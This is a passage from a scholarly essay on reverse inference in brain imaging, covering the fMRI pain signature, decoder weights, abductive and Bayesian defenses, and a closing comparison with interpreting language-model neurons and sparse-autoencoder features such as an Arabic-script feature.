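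Colin Klein made a related proposal in 2012, to use networks of regions, which Clark Glymour and Catherine Hanson took up in 2016. A region that takes part in many processes may work with different partners in each, so the combination could be more selective than any of its members. Shirer, Ryali and colleagues (2011) give some evidence that such combinations are informative in *Decoding Subject-Driven Cognitive States with Whole-Brain Connectivity Patterns*. They measured how activity in 90 regions was connected while people rested, recalled the events of their day, subtracted numbers or silently sang lyrics. A decoder trained on these connections identified the four states with 84% accuracy, and with 85% accuracy in a second group of people, compared with 25% for guessing in both cases. But the four activities are very different, and the result doesn't show how many other activities would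 produce the same connections as singing.

### The pain signature

The best-known pattern of this kind is a signature for physical pain, which Wager, Atlas and colleagues developed in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013) through four studies with 114 healthy people. In the first study, 20 people received warm or painfully hot stimuli on the left forearm and rated the pain. The researchers used Neurosynth to select brain regions relevant to pain, then used an algorithm to give each voxel in those regions the weight that best predicted the ratings. To apply the signature to a new scan, they multiplied each voxel's activity by its weight, added up the results, and counted a total above a threshold as pain.

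In the second study, they applied the same weights to 33 new people in a different scanner. The signature classified 93% of painful heat conditions as painful (its sensitivity) and 93% of harmless warmth conditions as not painful (its specificity), so its false-alarm rate was 7%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.93 / 0.07, or about 13, which is far higher than any ratio from Poldrack or Neurosynth for a single region.

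The figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers re-estimated the threshold on the second study's data. They kept the original threshold in the third study, a harder test. Its 40 participants had recently gone through a breakup and still felt intensely rejected. They received painful heat and warmth, and viewed photographs of the ex-partner and of a friend. Painful heat and the ex-partner's picture activate many of the same regions. The next table gives the likelihood ratios from these results and a later comparison.

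| Pain compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, second study | 93% | 93% | 13 |
| Warmth, third study | 85% | 78% | 3.9 |
| Picture of the ex-partner, third study | 85% | 73% | 3.1 |
| Negative emotion or cognitive control, 18 later studies | 73% | 92% | 9.1 |

The number of trials may explain part of the difference between the second and third studies. The second study averaged about 24 painful trials per person and the third only 8, and averaging more trials removes more noise. All of these ratios are for such averages, and the ratio for a single moment would be lower.

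The researchers also compared pairs of scans from the same person and classified the one with the stronger response as the more painful. They chose correctly between heat and the ex-partner's picture 95% of the time. But this method works only if researchers already know that one of the two scans was the painful one, which is often what they are trying to find out.

Del Pinal and Nathan's best support comes from patterns of activity within regions. Wager and colleagues applied the signature separately to the dorsal anterior cingulate, to the anterior insula with the neighboring cortex, and to an area that processes touch. Social pain activated each region as a whole, but the patterns within them distinguished heat from warmth, and heat from the ex-partner's picture, with an average accuracy of 78% in paired comparisons. They couldn't reliably distinguish the ex-partner from the friend. So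 although activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate is a poor sign of pain, the distribution of that activity may be a better one.

Later tests had mixed results. The last row of the table comes from *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, which pooled 18 studies of 15 people each, six on pain and twelve on emotion or cognitive control. *Brain mediators of negative affect-induced physical symptom reporting* reports that unpleasant stimuli slightly lowered the signature response in healthy people. But Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature*, found that it rose significantly when people struggled to breathe against a resistance, when they expected to, and when they tapped their fingers against their thumb. Harrison and colleagues, who include Wager, conclude that a significant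 response is not specific to pain. They tested only whether the response was above zero and had no painful condition for comparison, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for pain against finger-tapping. The ratio could still be high if painful heat produces a much larger response.

The likelihood also depends on the kind of pain. The algorithm was trained using heat on the forearm, and *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* reports that the signature increased differently with the intensity of heat and of pressure, and was strongest for the most intense heat. Someone in severe pain from another cause might score below a threshold set using heat. The signature does seem to reflect more than temperature, since *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* notes that it tracked reported pain more closely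 than the stimulus.

As with single regions, the false-alarm rate differs between alternative states such as warmth, heartbreak and shortness of breath, and researchers can find the rate for each one only by testing it.

### Choosing among many tasks

One way to deal with this is to train a decoder on more alternatives. Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009), in *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function*, used scans of 130 people, each of whom had performed one of eight tasks, such as judging rhymes or holding items in working memory. They trained the decoder on some people's scans and tested it on other people's, where it identified the right task 80% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A larger attempt with 26 tasks and 338 people reached 47% accuracy, according to slides from the Poldrack Lab.

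The evidence a label provides weakened less between the two studies than the drop in accuracy from 80% to 47% suggests. If the errors in the larger study were spread evenly over the other 25 labels, each wrong label would come up about 2% of the time. A label would then be about 22 times as probable when it was right as when some other task had taken place, compared with about 28 times in the smaller study. Errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, since similar tasks are easier to confuse, so these averages would hide how much weaker the evidence is between similar tasks. Still, whole-brain patterns clearly provide much stronger evidence than activity in Broca's area, where the ratio was 2.26.

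This is evidence about tasks, however, not about mental processes. Koyejo and Poldrack observe in *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Functional MRI* that even with carefully chosen control tasks, a scan often captures several processes at once. In *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022) tried to decode processes more directly. They trained a decoder on tens of thousands of brain images labeled with cognitive concepts, then tested it on studies that weren't used in training. But they took the labels from the words in each image's description, so a label can be wrong for the same reasons as in Neurosynth.

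### Decoders use whatever distinguishes the labels

Weiskopf formulates a principle that he thinks many decoding studies rely on: if a decoder can distinguish the activity from two tasks, the tasks involve different cognitive processes. He rejects it for three reasons. The most important for pattern-based reverse inference is that decoders are too sensitive. They use any difference between the labeled scans, even if it isn't part of the process of interest.

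If people press a button with the left hand in one task and the right hand in another, a decoder can tell the tasks apart perfectly from activity in motor cortex, even if both involve the same thinking. Researchers can leave motor cortex out of the analysis, but they can't remove every irrelevant difference this way, because some occur within the regions they want to study.

Weak signals are also widespread. In Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson's study, the decoder reached 81% accuracy with about 215,000 voxels, and still reached 51% with only the 24,000 or so voxels whose activity fell during the tasks. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* cites another study, in which 30% of all voxels, in "virtually every major cortical and subcortical division", could be used to decode whether people were receiving reinforcement. It's hard to believe that the function of all these areas is to process reinforcement.

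It might seem that the weights would show which voxels matter, but a voxel can have a large weight and contain no information about the task. Weiskopf takes an example of this from a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues, and a simple version is easy to work through. Let y be 1 during one task and −1 during the other. Two channels (voxels or regions) record:

x1 = y + d

x2 = d / 2

Here d is a disturbance that has nothing to do with the task, such as a slow drift in blood flow. The first channel contains the signal mixed with the disturbance. The second contains only the disturbance, at half the strength. The best decoder is:

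y = x1 − 2 × x2

If d is 3 during the first task, the channels read 4 and 1.5, and the decoder gives 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. With the same d during the second task, they read 2 and 1.5, and the decoder gives 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −1. The decoder is always right because it uses the second channel to cancel the disturbance in the first. The channel that carries no signal therefore gets a weight twice as large as the channel that does.

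Suppose d varies from scan to scan, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The first channel alone would identify the task about 63% of the time. The second alone would do no better than chance, because its likelihood ratio is always 1. Anyone who read the weights as a map of where the process takes place would pick the wrong channel.

Jessica Schrouff and Janaina Mourão-Miranda objected in 2018 that this happens only when the signal is weak compared with the noise. Weiskopf answers that researchers often don't know how strong the signal is in a given region, so they can't rule the problem out. The problem is also smaller when each channel has its own independent noise. If that noise has variance v and the disturbance d has variance D, then in the best linear decoder the second weight is 2D / (D + 4v) times as large as the first, ignoring the minus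 sign. With no independent noise this is 2, as above. When D equals v it is 0.4, so the empty channel still has some weight, but less than the one with the signal. The example is therefore extreme, but shared disturbances such as head motion and scanner drift are common in fMRI. Haufe and colleagues showed that researchers can sometimes recover the underlying signal when the noise follows a normal distribution, but according to Weiskopf this doesn't work for noise from motion and drift.

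### Accurate decoders can have unstable weights

The weights also depend on choices that researchers make before training. Most algorithms have a setting, called the regularization parameter, that controls how strongly they favor simple sets of weights over ones that fit the training scans closely. In a 2012 study that Weiskopf cites, Peter Rasmussen and colleagues varied this setting and measured the decoder's accuracy and how similar its weight maps were when they retrained it on different data. Accuracy was highest, at about 72%, when the maps were uncorrelated, and it fell to about 50% as the correlation between maps rose to 0.5.

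If many voxels carry overlapping information, the map of a decoder's weights can change while its predictions stay nearly the same. When the activity of two neighboring voxels rises and falls together, the decoder can rely on either one, and chance variation in the training data determines which gets the weight.

In 2017, Luca Baldassarre and colleagues compared six algorithms that favor solutions using few voxels, with slightly more encouraging results. The best algorithms agreed on which five regions had the largest weights, though not on their order, and their maps included anywhere from 10 to 106 regions in total. There was still a trade-off between accuracy and stability. One common method reached 85% accuracy when its maps overlapped by just under 0.6 (on a scale corrected for chance), but only about 65% when they overlapped by 0.7. A researcher who interprets the map of the most accurate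 decoder is therefore relying on a result that might change if the analysis were repeated.

### Why weights don't measure causes

Even a stable and accurate map would not show which activity causes the behavior or carries out the process. An algorithm chooses weights to predict labels, and a good predictor, like a biomarker, need not be a cause. For example, a decoder can identify a picture from the brain activity that the picture caused.

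Likewise, in the algebra above, the second channel has the largest weight, but changing its activity directly would not affect the task-related signal in the first. The algorithm may also give no weight to a voxel that does carry out the process, if another voxel follows it closely with less noise and receives all the weight instead.

Predicting a choice before a person is aware of making it doesn't settle whether the brain activity encodes an intention. In a 2013 study, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues let people choose freely whether to add or subtract two numbers. Activity in two regions predicted the choice with 59% accuracy four seconds before people were aware of having decided. The researchers concluded that these regions encode the intention before it becomes conscious. But the activity might reflect something that only biases the choice, such as what the person did on the last trial.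 Also, a label with 59% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

In 2019, J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticized a related assumption that they call the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They object that researchers may be able to decode information that the rest of the brain never uses. Primary visual cortex is a plausible example, since researchers can use its activity to help distinguish complex visual features that the region probably doesn't compute with.

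One way to test whether the brain uses decodable information is to see whether that information predicts behavior. In 2018, Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues used activity all along the visual pathway that identifies objects to decode whether people were looking at something animate. Only some of these regions had activity related to how fast people categorized the pictures. Weiskopf would use decoding in this way, to find candidate regions for further study. A correlation with reaction times narrows the list of candidates but doesn't prove that a region contributes to the decision.

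### Patterns that are as unselective as regions

The problems with weights matter only to someone who wants to interpret the weights. Weiskopf also gives an example in which the pattern itself is ambiguous. In 2009, André Knops and colleagues scanned people while they moved their eyes left or right, and trained a decoder on six regions. It identified the direction with about 70% accuracy. They then applied the decoder for one of these regions, the back of the superior parietal lobule, to scans of the same people doing mental arithmetic, without further training. It labeled 61% of additions as rightward movements and 49% of subtractions as leftward ones, or 55% correct overall if adding corresponds to looking right and subtracting to looking left. Knops and colleagues concluded that the region takes part in computations behind both eye movements and arithmetic.

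This is a problem for reverse inference. Suppose that the decoder for this region alone is also 70% accurate for both directions. The label "rightward" is then 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3, times as likely for a rightward movement as for a leftward one. But it is only 0.70 / 0.61, or about 1.15, times as likely for a rightward movement as for an addition. Finding this pattern in a new task would therefore give almost no evidence about whether the person was looking right or adding. The decoder also doesn't help determine whether the region does something more abstract that both activities require, such as shifting attention along a line.

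The arithmetic result is weak, and the decoder did no better than chance on subtraction. Many patterns are probably less ambiguous than this, as the comparisons with emotion suggest for the pain signature. But a pattern isn't guaranteed to come from only one process, so its selectivity has to be tested, just as a region's does.

### Which process, and how the brain carries it out

Nathan and Del Pinal reply to much of this in *The Future of Cognitive Neuroscience?* (2017). They distinguish the question of how the brain implements a process from that of "which cognitive processes are more or less likely to be engaged" in a disputed task. They think reverse inference should answer only the second question. In Weiskopf's terms, this limits reverse inference to predictive conclusions.

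The reply answers the objections about stability and causality. Two decoders might have quite different weight maps but both distinguish recollection from familiarity in held-out scans. A psychologist who only wants to know which one took place can use either decoder, whether the voxels with large weights carry out recollection, follow it or cancel noise. Weiskopf considers decoders extraordinarily useful for predictive reverse inference, but objects that many researchers go on to draw functional conclusions from them. Nathan and Del Pinal don't need those conclusions.

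But the reply doesn't remove the problem of sensitivity, because a decoder can track a confound even when the only question is which process took place. Difficulty may again be a confound, because recalling the details of an image may take more effort than judging whether a word is familiar. If the decoder picks up effort, it will still do well on the held-out blocks, where effort and recollection go together as they did in training. Testing on held-out data protects against chance patterns in the training scans, but it doesn't protect against a confound that both sets share. The decoder may then fail in the second phase, where people can recollect something easily or make an effort and recollect nothing.

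The labels also depend on forward inference, as they did for the invented word tasks, because researchers have to assume that people followed the instructions to recollect or to rely on familiarity. A more accurate decoder would not help if "recollection" turned out to be two processes. Roskies connects the problems of forward inference with the unsettled question of which mental processes psychologists should distinguish, and suggests using artificial neural networks to make progress on that question.

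Nathan and Del Pinal acknowledge that applying a decoder to a disputed task always involves some change from the training task, and they cite studies in which decoders still worked after such a change. One decoder identified speech sounds in voices it had not been trained on. Another, trained on scans of people who were shown striped patterns but not attending to them, could tell which of two orientations people were holding in memory while they looked at a blank screen. These results are encouraging, but success in a new task doesn't always mean that the same process is at work. Knops's decoder also performed above chance in a new task, and Weiskopf takes this as a sign of ambiguity. In the memory study, the experimenters could check the decoder's labels because they had told people which orientation to remember, but nobody can check the labels in a disputed task.

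Suppose again that the decoder in the recognition experiment is 80% accurate on held-out blocks, but that its accuracy falls to 60% in the second phase because the task has changed. If people always relied on recollection, as the default account predicts, the decoder would label 60% of their scans as recollection. A researcher who still assumed 80% accuracy would conclude that people had used recollection only two-thirds of the time, and would count this against the default account. So mixed labels alone are weak evidence for the rival account.

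Nathan and Del Pinal report that contextual cues determined which source of information people used. If the decoder's labels varied with the cues, a general loss of accuracy can't explain the result, since random errors would occur equally often with every cue. The cues might still have changed the activity in some way unrelated to memory. Experimenters could test for this by presenting the same cues in the training phase, while telling people which kind of memory to use, and checking whether the decoder's errors depend on the cue.

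## Treating reverse inference as a search for explanations

The defenses so far try to get stronger evidence from brain activity. Researchers can also leave the evidence as it is and change what they conclude from it. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2022), take this approach by developing Poldrack's passing remark that reverse inference is abductive. Abduction means reasoning from a fact to something that would explain it, as when a doctor sees a fever and white spots on a patient's tonsils and diagnoses strep throat. Peirce gave it roughly this form:

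1. We observe a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In one of his examples, people find fossils of fish far inland, and suppose that the sea once covered the land. Calzavarini and Cevolani write reverse inference in the same way:

1. We observe activation ACT.
2. If process COG were taking place, ACT would be a matter of course.
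3. So there is reason to suspect that COG is taking place.

This conclusion is weaker than the one in Poldrack's version, that the task engages the process. There can be reason to suspect that a task engages a process even when it doesn't, so it matters less that the argument is deductively invalid.

Calzavarini and Cevolani's version of Peirce's argument unfortunately leaves out the word "surprising", which covers selectivity. The likelihood is high if the activation would be a matter of course given the process, and the false-alarm rate is low if the activation would be surprising otherwise, so Peirce's two premises together describe a high likelihood ratio. The insula activation in Lindstrom's iPhone study isn't surprising, because so many tasks activate the insula. Activation in Broca's area is more surprising, but it is hardly a matter of course during language processing, since most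 language comparisons in BrainMap didn't activate the area.

### Accepting an explanation or only suggesting one

Philosophers disagree about how much abduction can justify. Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 for "inference to the best explanation", in which we accept the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Norwood Russell Hanson had earlier treated abduction as a way of discovering hypotheses, which scientists must then test by other means. Peirce seems to have held both views at different times.

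Calzavarini and Cevolani apply this distinction to imaging. In strong reverse inference, a researcher compares the processes that could explain an activation and tentatively accepts the best explanation. In weak reverse inference, the researcher uses the activation only to find a hypothesis worth testing, either by selecting an existing one or by creating a new one.

They admit that the line isn't sharp, since anyone who picks a hypothesis as promising must think it somewhat plausible. But they argue that critics of reverse inference have targeted the strong version, and that the resulting skepticism has spread to the weak one, which the literature has mostly ignored. The weak version did have some earlier support besides Poldrack's own recommendation. *Philosophical issues in neuroimaging* (2010) discusses fMRI as exploratory rather than confirmatory evidence.

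### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best explanation researchers have considered may only be the best of a bad lot, because the true one may not have occurred to them. Calzavarini and Cevolani see this objection in Yarkoni's complaint that Lieberman and Eisenberger compared pain with only three other groups of terms. Machery avoids the problem by concluding only that the evidence favors one hypothesis over another, since both could still be false. The objection still applies to strong reverse inference, in which researchers go on to accept one of the hypotheses.

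For example, a researcher might consider fear, surprise and disgust equally probable, and know that they activate a region 60%, 20% and 10% of the time, respectively. If exactly one of the three is occurring, activation makes fear 67% probable. But suppose there was initially a 50% chance that some other process was occurring instead, and that such processes activate the region 40% of the time on average. Fear is then still the best explanation on the list, but it is only 29% probable, and there is a 57% probability that the explanation isn't on the list.

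One remedy is a longer list, such as all of Neurosynth's terms, but this helps only with processes that the literature has already named. A researcher can also accept the best candidate only if it makes the activation probable, which would exclude a process that activates the region 15% of the time. A third option is to set aside some probability for unlisted explanations, as in the example, but this brings back the catch-all hypothesis, and the figures of 50% and 40% would usually be guesses.

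A different kind of evidence is probably more useful. Calzavarini and Cevolani note that researchers increasingly combine Neurosynth with studies of patients and with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in a brain region. An unlisted process might explain the activation, but it would also have to explain why people do worse at a task when stimulation disrupts the region.

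Calling reverse inference an inference to the best explanation doesn't make any particular inference reliable. Coraci, Douven and Cevolani (2024), in *Inference to the best neuroscientific explanation*, agree with the classification but argue that we have to decide case by case whether an inference is warranted.

### Raising a probability and making it high

Strong reverse inference also needs a way to decide which explanation is best. Coraci, Calzavarini and Cevolani (2023), in *Reverse Inference, Abduction, and Probability in Cognitive Neuroscience*, analyze reverse inference in both abductive and Bayesian terms. In a poster, *Reverse inference, Bayesian confirmation, and the neuroscience of moral reasoning*, two of them give a Bayesian treatment that measures support by the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood ratio between a process and the catch-all. Poldrack calculated this ratio for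 Broca's area. On this view, an activation confirms a process if it raises the probability of the process at all, which happens whenever the Bayes factor is above 1. The process may still be improbable after it is confirmed, and a process can be probable even if the activation doesn't confirm it.

The next table shows three invented hypotheses about one activation. The hypothesized processes can occur together, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

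| Process | Prior | Bayes factor | Posterior | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Fear | 0.02 | 10 | 0.17 | +0.15 |

Attention has the highest posterior, although the activation slightly lowered its probability. Fear has the highest Bayes factor, although it is probably absent. If we measure support by the change in probability, surprise has the most support. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that Yarkoni ranks hypotheses by their posteriors while Poldrack used the Bayes factor, and that neuroscientists haven't discussed how the two measures are related. Neurosynth's uniform prior makes all three rankings agree, so the difference is easy to miss there.

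The right measure depends on the researcher's goal. Accepting that a process took place requires a high posterior, so a large Bayes factor isn't enough. The Bayes factor seems more useful for choosing what to test next, because attention was almost certain before the scan and the activation gives no new reason to study it. Peirce sometimes preferred risky hypotheses that might open up new research, which he called choosing "uberty" over security.

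Calzavarini and Cevolani think Yarkoni's pessimism about strong reverse inference is unwarranted as long as researchers have no agreed way to compare explanations. This is only partly convincing, because a different way of comparing explanations might change which one ranks first but wouldn't make an improbable explanation probable.

### What the explanation has to explain

In *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain*, Elber-Dorozko accepts inference to the best explanation but argues that it requires a different idea of function. Neuroscientists often say that neurons have a function if they play a causal role in some capacity. Neurons in early visual cortex, for example, respond to the orientation of what an animal sees, and this helps the animal recognize objects. But their role in recognizing objects doesn't explain why they respond to orientation, just as the use of mercury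 in thermometers doesn't explain why mercury expands when heated. Elber-Dorozko argues that a function can explain the activity only if it is part of the system's history, as when natural selection favored animals whose neurons responded in this way.

Elber-Dorozko compares two studies of how animals track which way their heads are facing. Both support a model in which the possible states form a ring and the brain represents one direction at a time. In the fruit fly, the neurons lie in a physical ring, and the position of a single bump of activity on it closely follows the fly's head direction. In the mouse, the neurons are scattered among others in part of the thalamus, and researchers found a ring only after using statistics to reduce the whole population's activity to a few dimensions. The position on this abstract ring also closely follows head direction.

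Elber-Dorozko finds the case for representation much more convincing in the fly than in the mouse, because it's hard to see how such an orderly structure could have arisen unless selection shaped it to represent direction. In the mouse, some neurons might track head direction only as a by-product of a larger navigation system. Elber-Dorozko therefore wants neuroscientists to pay more attention to anatomy, gene expression and development.

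This argument applies to functional reverse inference, and gives another reason to doubt that activation alone can show what a region is for. Predictive reverse inference doesn't depend on a region's evolutionary history, because a person's fear can explain why their amygdala is active now, whatever the amygdala evolved to do.

### Finding hypotheses in databases

Calzavarini and Cevolani's most ambitious example of weak reverse inference is a 2017 study of the left dorsal premotor cortex, in the frontal lobe, by Sarah Genon and colleagues. They first divided the area into five subregions by its patterns of connectivity. They then searched BrainMap for experiments that activated each subregion, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate which kinds of process and task were most probable given the activation.

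One subregion, toward the front and bottom of the area, was associated with tasks involving explicit long-term memory, imagining objects or scenes, and deception. Genon and colleagues suggested that all three depend on a single "core computational function". In 2018, they described it as sequential processing in space or time, which the brain might use to make predictions. Calzavarini and Cevolani count this proposal as creative abduction because it introduces a process to explain associations that had seemed unrelated.

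They describe no later test of the hypothesis, and Genon and colleagues presented it as speculation. An experimenter could test it by asking people to remember either a set of pictures or the order in which the pictures appeared, with the two tasks matched for difficulty. If the subregion carries out sequential processing, it should be more active when people remember order, and disrupting it should impair memory for order more than memory for the pictures.

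However, the hypothesis may be too abstract to be useful. In a 2005 paper on "cognitive ontology", or which mental processes psychologists should recognize, Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed that part of the left fusiform gyrus, which is active in many kinds of tasks, performs "sensorimotor integration". Klein's doubts about such abstract descriptions, in *Cognitive ontology and region- versus network-oriented analyses*, apply here too. Remembering, imagining and lying all unfold in sequence, but so does nearly everything people do in a scanner. Unless the hypothesis also specifies tasks that don't need sequential processing, it's hard to know what result would count against it.

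Calzavarini and Cevolani's other examples are less speculative. In 2016, Wolfgang Pauli and colleagues studied the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that researchers usually associate with reward. They divided it into five zones and used Neurosynth to calculate how much more often studies that used a given term reported activation in each zone than other studies did. One zone was associated with working memory and arithmetic, and another with language and empathy. The researchers suggested that earlier work had missed these associations because studies of such functions mostly report activity in the cortex.

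The remaining example is a 2020 study of people with atypical numbers of sex chromosomes. Xenophontos and colleagues scanned 301 participants and mapped how cortical thickness varied with the number of sex chromosomes. They compared this map with Neurosynth maps for 50 topics and kept every topic with a correlation of at least 0.1, positive or negative. Areas that were thicker in people with more sex chromosomes matched maps for emotion, pain and inhibition, while thinner areas matched maps for vision, movement, arithmetic and attention. A correlation of 0.1 means that two maps share only 1% of their variance, which is very little even for choosing what to study next and would be no basis for accepting a conclusion.

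Two of these studies look for the functions of regions, and the third starts from cortical thickness instead of activity. None uses activity in a new scan to infer what the participants were thinking. So they support using databases to find hypotheses, but are less informative about the ordinary case in which a researcher sees an unexpected activation and wonders what caused it.

### Whether the weak version answers the selectivity critique

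For that case, defenders of the weak version mostly accept the critique. They treat the process only as a hypothesis to test, so they don't dispute that the activation is poor evidence for that process.

Selectivity still matters, because it determines how good the suggestions are. If a researcher thought a task had a 5% chance of involving language, activation in Broca's area, with a likelihood ratio of 2.26, would raise that chance to about 11%. A laboratory that tested the language hypothesis after 100 such activations could expect the hypothesis to be right about 11 times, compared with 5 times in 100 tests chosen without the scans. A ratio of 10 would raise the number to about 34, and a ratio of 1 would leave it at 5. So a region that is too unselective to support a conclusion can still save researchers some work, provided that each test takes so little effort that they can accept most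 of them failing.

The test also has to be able to fail. A second study that uses a similar task and finds the same region active is a weak test of the explanation, because whatever else could have caused the first activation could also have caused the second.

### Problems with forward inference

Weak reverse inference leaves the justification to later experiments. If those are imaging experiments that assign processes to regions, they depend on forward inference. Roskies argued in an October 2025 talk that neuroscientists underestimate the problems of forward inference. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), from two months earlier, lists no article or chapter devoted to this argument, but at least two known problems support her view.

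One concerns how researchers isolate a process. They usually compare two tasks that are supposed to differ only in that process, and subtract the activity in one from the activity in the other. As Calzavarini and Cevolani note, this relies on the disputed assumption of "pure insertion", that adding a process leaves the others unchanged. If people look at words more carefully when they have to judge what the words mean, the difference will include extra visual activity, which researchers may then link to meaning.

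Another problem is that different tasks for "the same" process may measure different things. *How to build a cognitive ontology* gives the example of working memory, which has no standard test. In an n-back task, people say whether each item matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. In a digit span task, they repeat a list of numbers. In a delayed match-to-sample task, they see an item and try to recognize it after a pause. Researchers use all three tasks to measure working memory, but it is debatable whether the tasks measure exactly the same process.

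This can distort a reverse inference even when the database is large. For example, a region might be active in 80% of n-back studies, 20% of digit span studies and 20% of studies without working memory. If half of the working-memory studies use each task, the region is active in 50% of them overall, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5. But the ratio is 4 for the n-back task and 1 for digit span. If the tasks engage different processes, the combined ratio of 2.5 is wrong for both.

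Roskies may therefore be right that critics have blamed the reverse step too much. But this doesn't make reverse inference more reliable, because the errors carry over into it. To correct the figure of 2.5, researchers would have to find out whether "working memory" is one process or several.

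## Reading a network component from the inputs that activate it

Researchers who study artificial neural networks make an inference much like reverse inference. A network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons, and a neuron's activation is a number that depends on the input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each neuron has an activation for every token. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run the network on a large collection of text and look for what the passages that activate the neuron most strongly have in common. They then write a label, such as "legal language", or have another language model write it. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), most methods for describing neurons give each one a single description.

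Many neurons don't fit a single description. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a layer's activations as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active on any one token. Each direction combines many neurons and has its own activation. Researchers call these directions features and label them the same way they label neurons.

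### What carries over from brain imaging

Someone makes a reverse inference when they see that a component is active and conclude from its label that the text is in Arabic. The terms correspond as follows.

| In brain imaging | In a language model |
|---|---|
| The process of interest is taking place | The input has some property, such as being in Arabic script |
| Prior | Share of all tokens that have the property |
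| Likelihood | Share of tokens with the property that activate the component |
| False-alarm rate | Share of tokens without the property that activate it |
| Posterior | Share of the activating tokens that have the property |

Several obstacles to reverse inference disappear in artificial networks. As Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. They measure activation directly instead of through blood oxygenation, and they can calculate likelihoods from counts over millions of tokens instead of estimating them from published coordinates. If a computer can check whether an input has the property being studied, researchers don't have to assume, as they do with human participants, that instructions were followed. Even the catch-all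 hypothesis is easier to handle, because researchers can count how often other kinds of input occur in a given collection of text.

But a component can still be active on many unrelated inputs, like the neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text. The counts also cover only the text that someone chose to count. And many properties are hard for a computer to check. Bricken and colleagues give the example of whether a text is about fantasy games.

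Inferring fear also differs from inferring Arabic script because fear happens in a person, whereas the script is a property of the text that anyone can check by looking. This makes labels easy to test, but it also means the researcher could often have reached the conclusion more directly. The more interesting claim is usually the functional one, that the network itself detects Arabic and uses this to produce its output.

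### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues provide unusually good data for testing the likelihoodist defense. They trained an autoencoder on a layer of 512 neurons and obtained 4,096 features. One feature is active on text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. To check this, they scored each token by how much more probable it is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active.

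These two figures give a likelihood ratio. The posterior odds of Arabic are 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3, and the prior odds are 0.0013 / 0.9987, or about 0.0013. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives a ratio of about 3,300. By comparison, the ratio was 13 for the pain signature on its best test and 2.26 for Broca's area. The ratio also varies with the strength of the activation.

| Activity of the feature | Share of these tokens in Arabic script | Likelihood ratio | Posterior if one token in a million is Arabic |
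|---|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | 260 | 0.03% |
| Active at any level | 81% | 3,300 | 0.3% |
| Above 5 | 98% | 38,000 | 3.6% |

The last column assumes that the likelihoods stay the same in text where Arabic is much rarer. About 997 out of 1,000 activations are then false alarms, even though the feature is just as selective. This case is as favorable to Machery's defense as any, since the activation is extremely strong evidence for Arabic over not-Arabic. But a likelihood ratio in the thousands still doesn't make a very rare property probable. This would matter to anyone who wanted to use a component to detect something rare, such as a particular kind of dangerous request.

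Arabic usually comes in long runs, so two neighboring activations are better evidence than one. If false alarms on neighboring tokens were independent, the two likelihood ratios would multiply to about 11 million, and the posterior for a one-in-a-million property would be 91%. The true posterior should be lower, because false alarms probably aren't independent: whatever causes one may well continue into the next token.

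The likelihoods would probably change too, because the false-alarm rate depends on the non-Arabic text in the collection. Bricken and colleagues report that a similar feature for Hebrew is weakly active on other languages with their own scripts. If the Arabic feature has the same tendency, its ratio would be higher than 3,300 in a collection of English novels and lower in a collection of Hebrew and Russian newspapers. So the ratio of 3,300 depends on the training data as well as the feature.

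The ratio also doesn't measure how much Arabic the feature misses. It would be the same if the feature were active on all Arabic tokens and one in 3,300 others, or on a tenth of Arabic tokens and one in 33,000 others. Bricken and colleagues found that the feature was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another feature was active instead. They report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and the Arabic score. If both were yes-or-no variables, this correlation and the 81% figure would imply that the feature is active on about two-thirds of Arabic tokens. This estimate is rough because the correlation also depends on how strongly the feature activates.

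Bricken and colleagues say they chose this feature and a few others because these were easy to analyze. Most labels describe properties that have no clear definition, so nobody can calculate such a precise ratio for them.

### A neuron with three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron that is a good test of the task-specific defense. They studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model, using sentences from four datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". Among sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets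 would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

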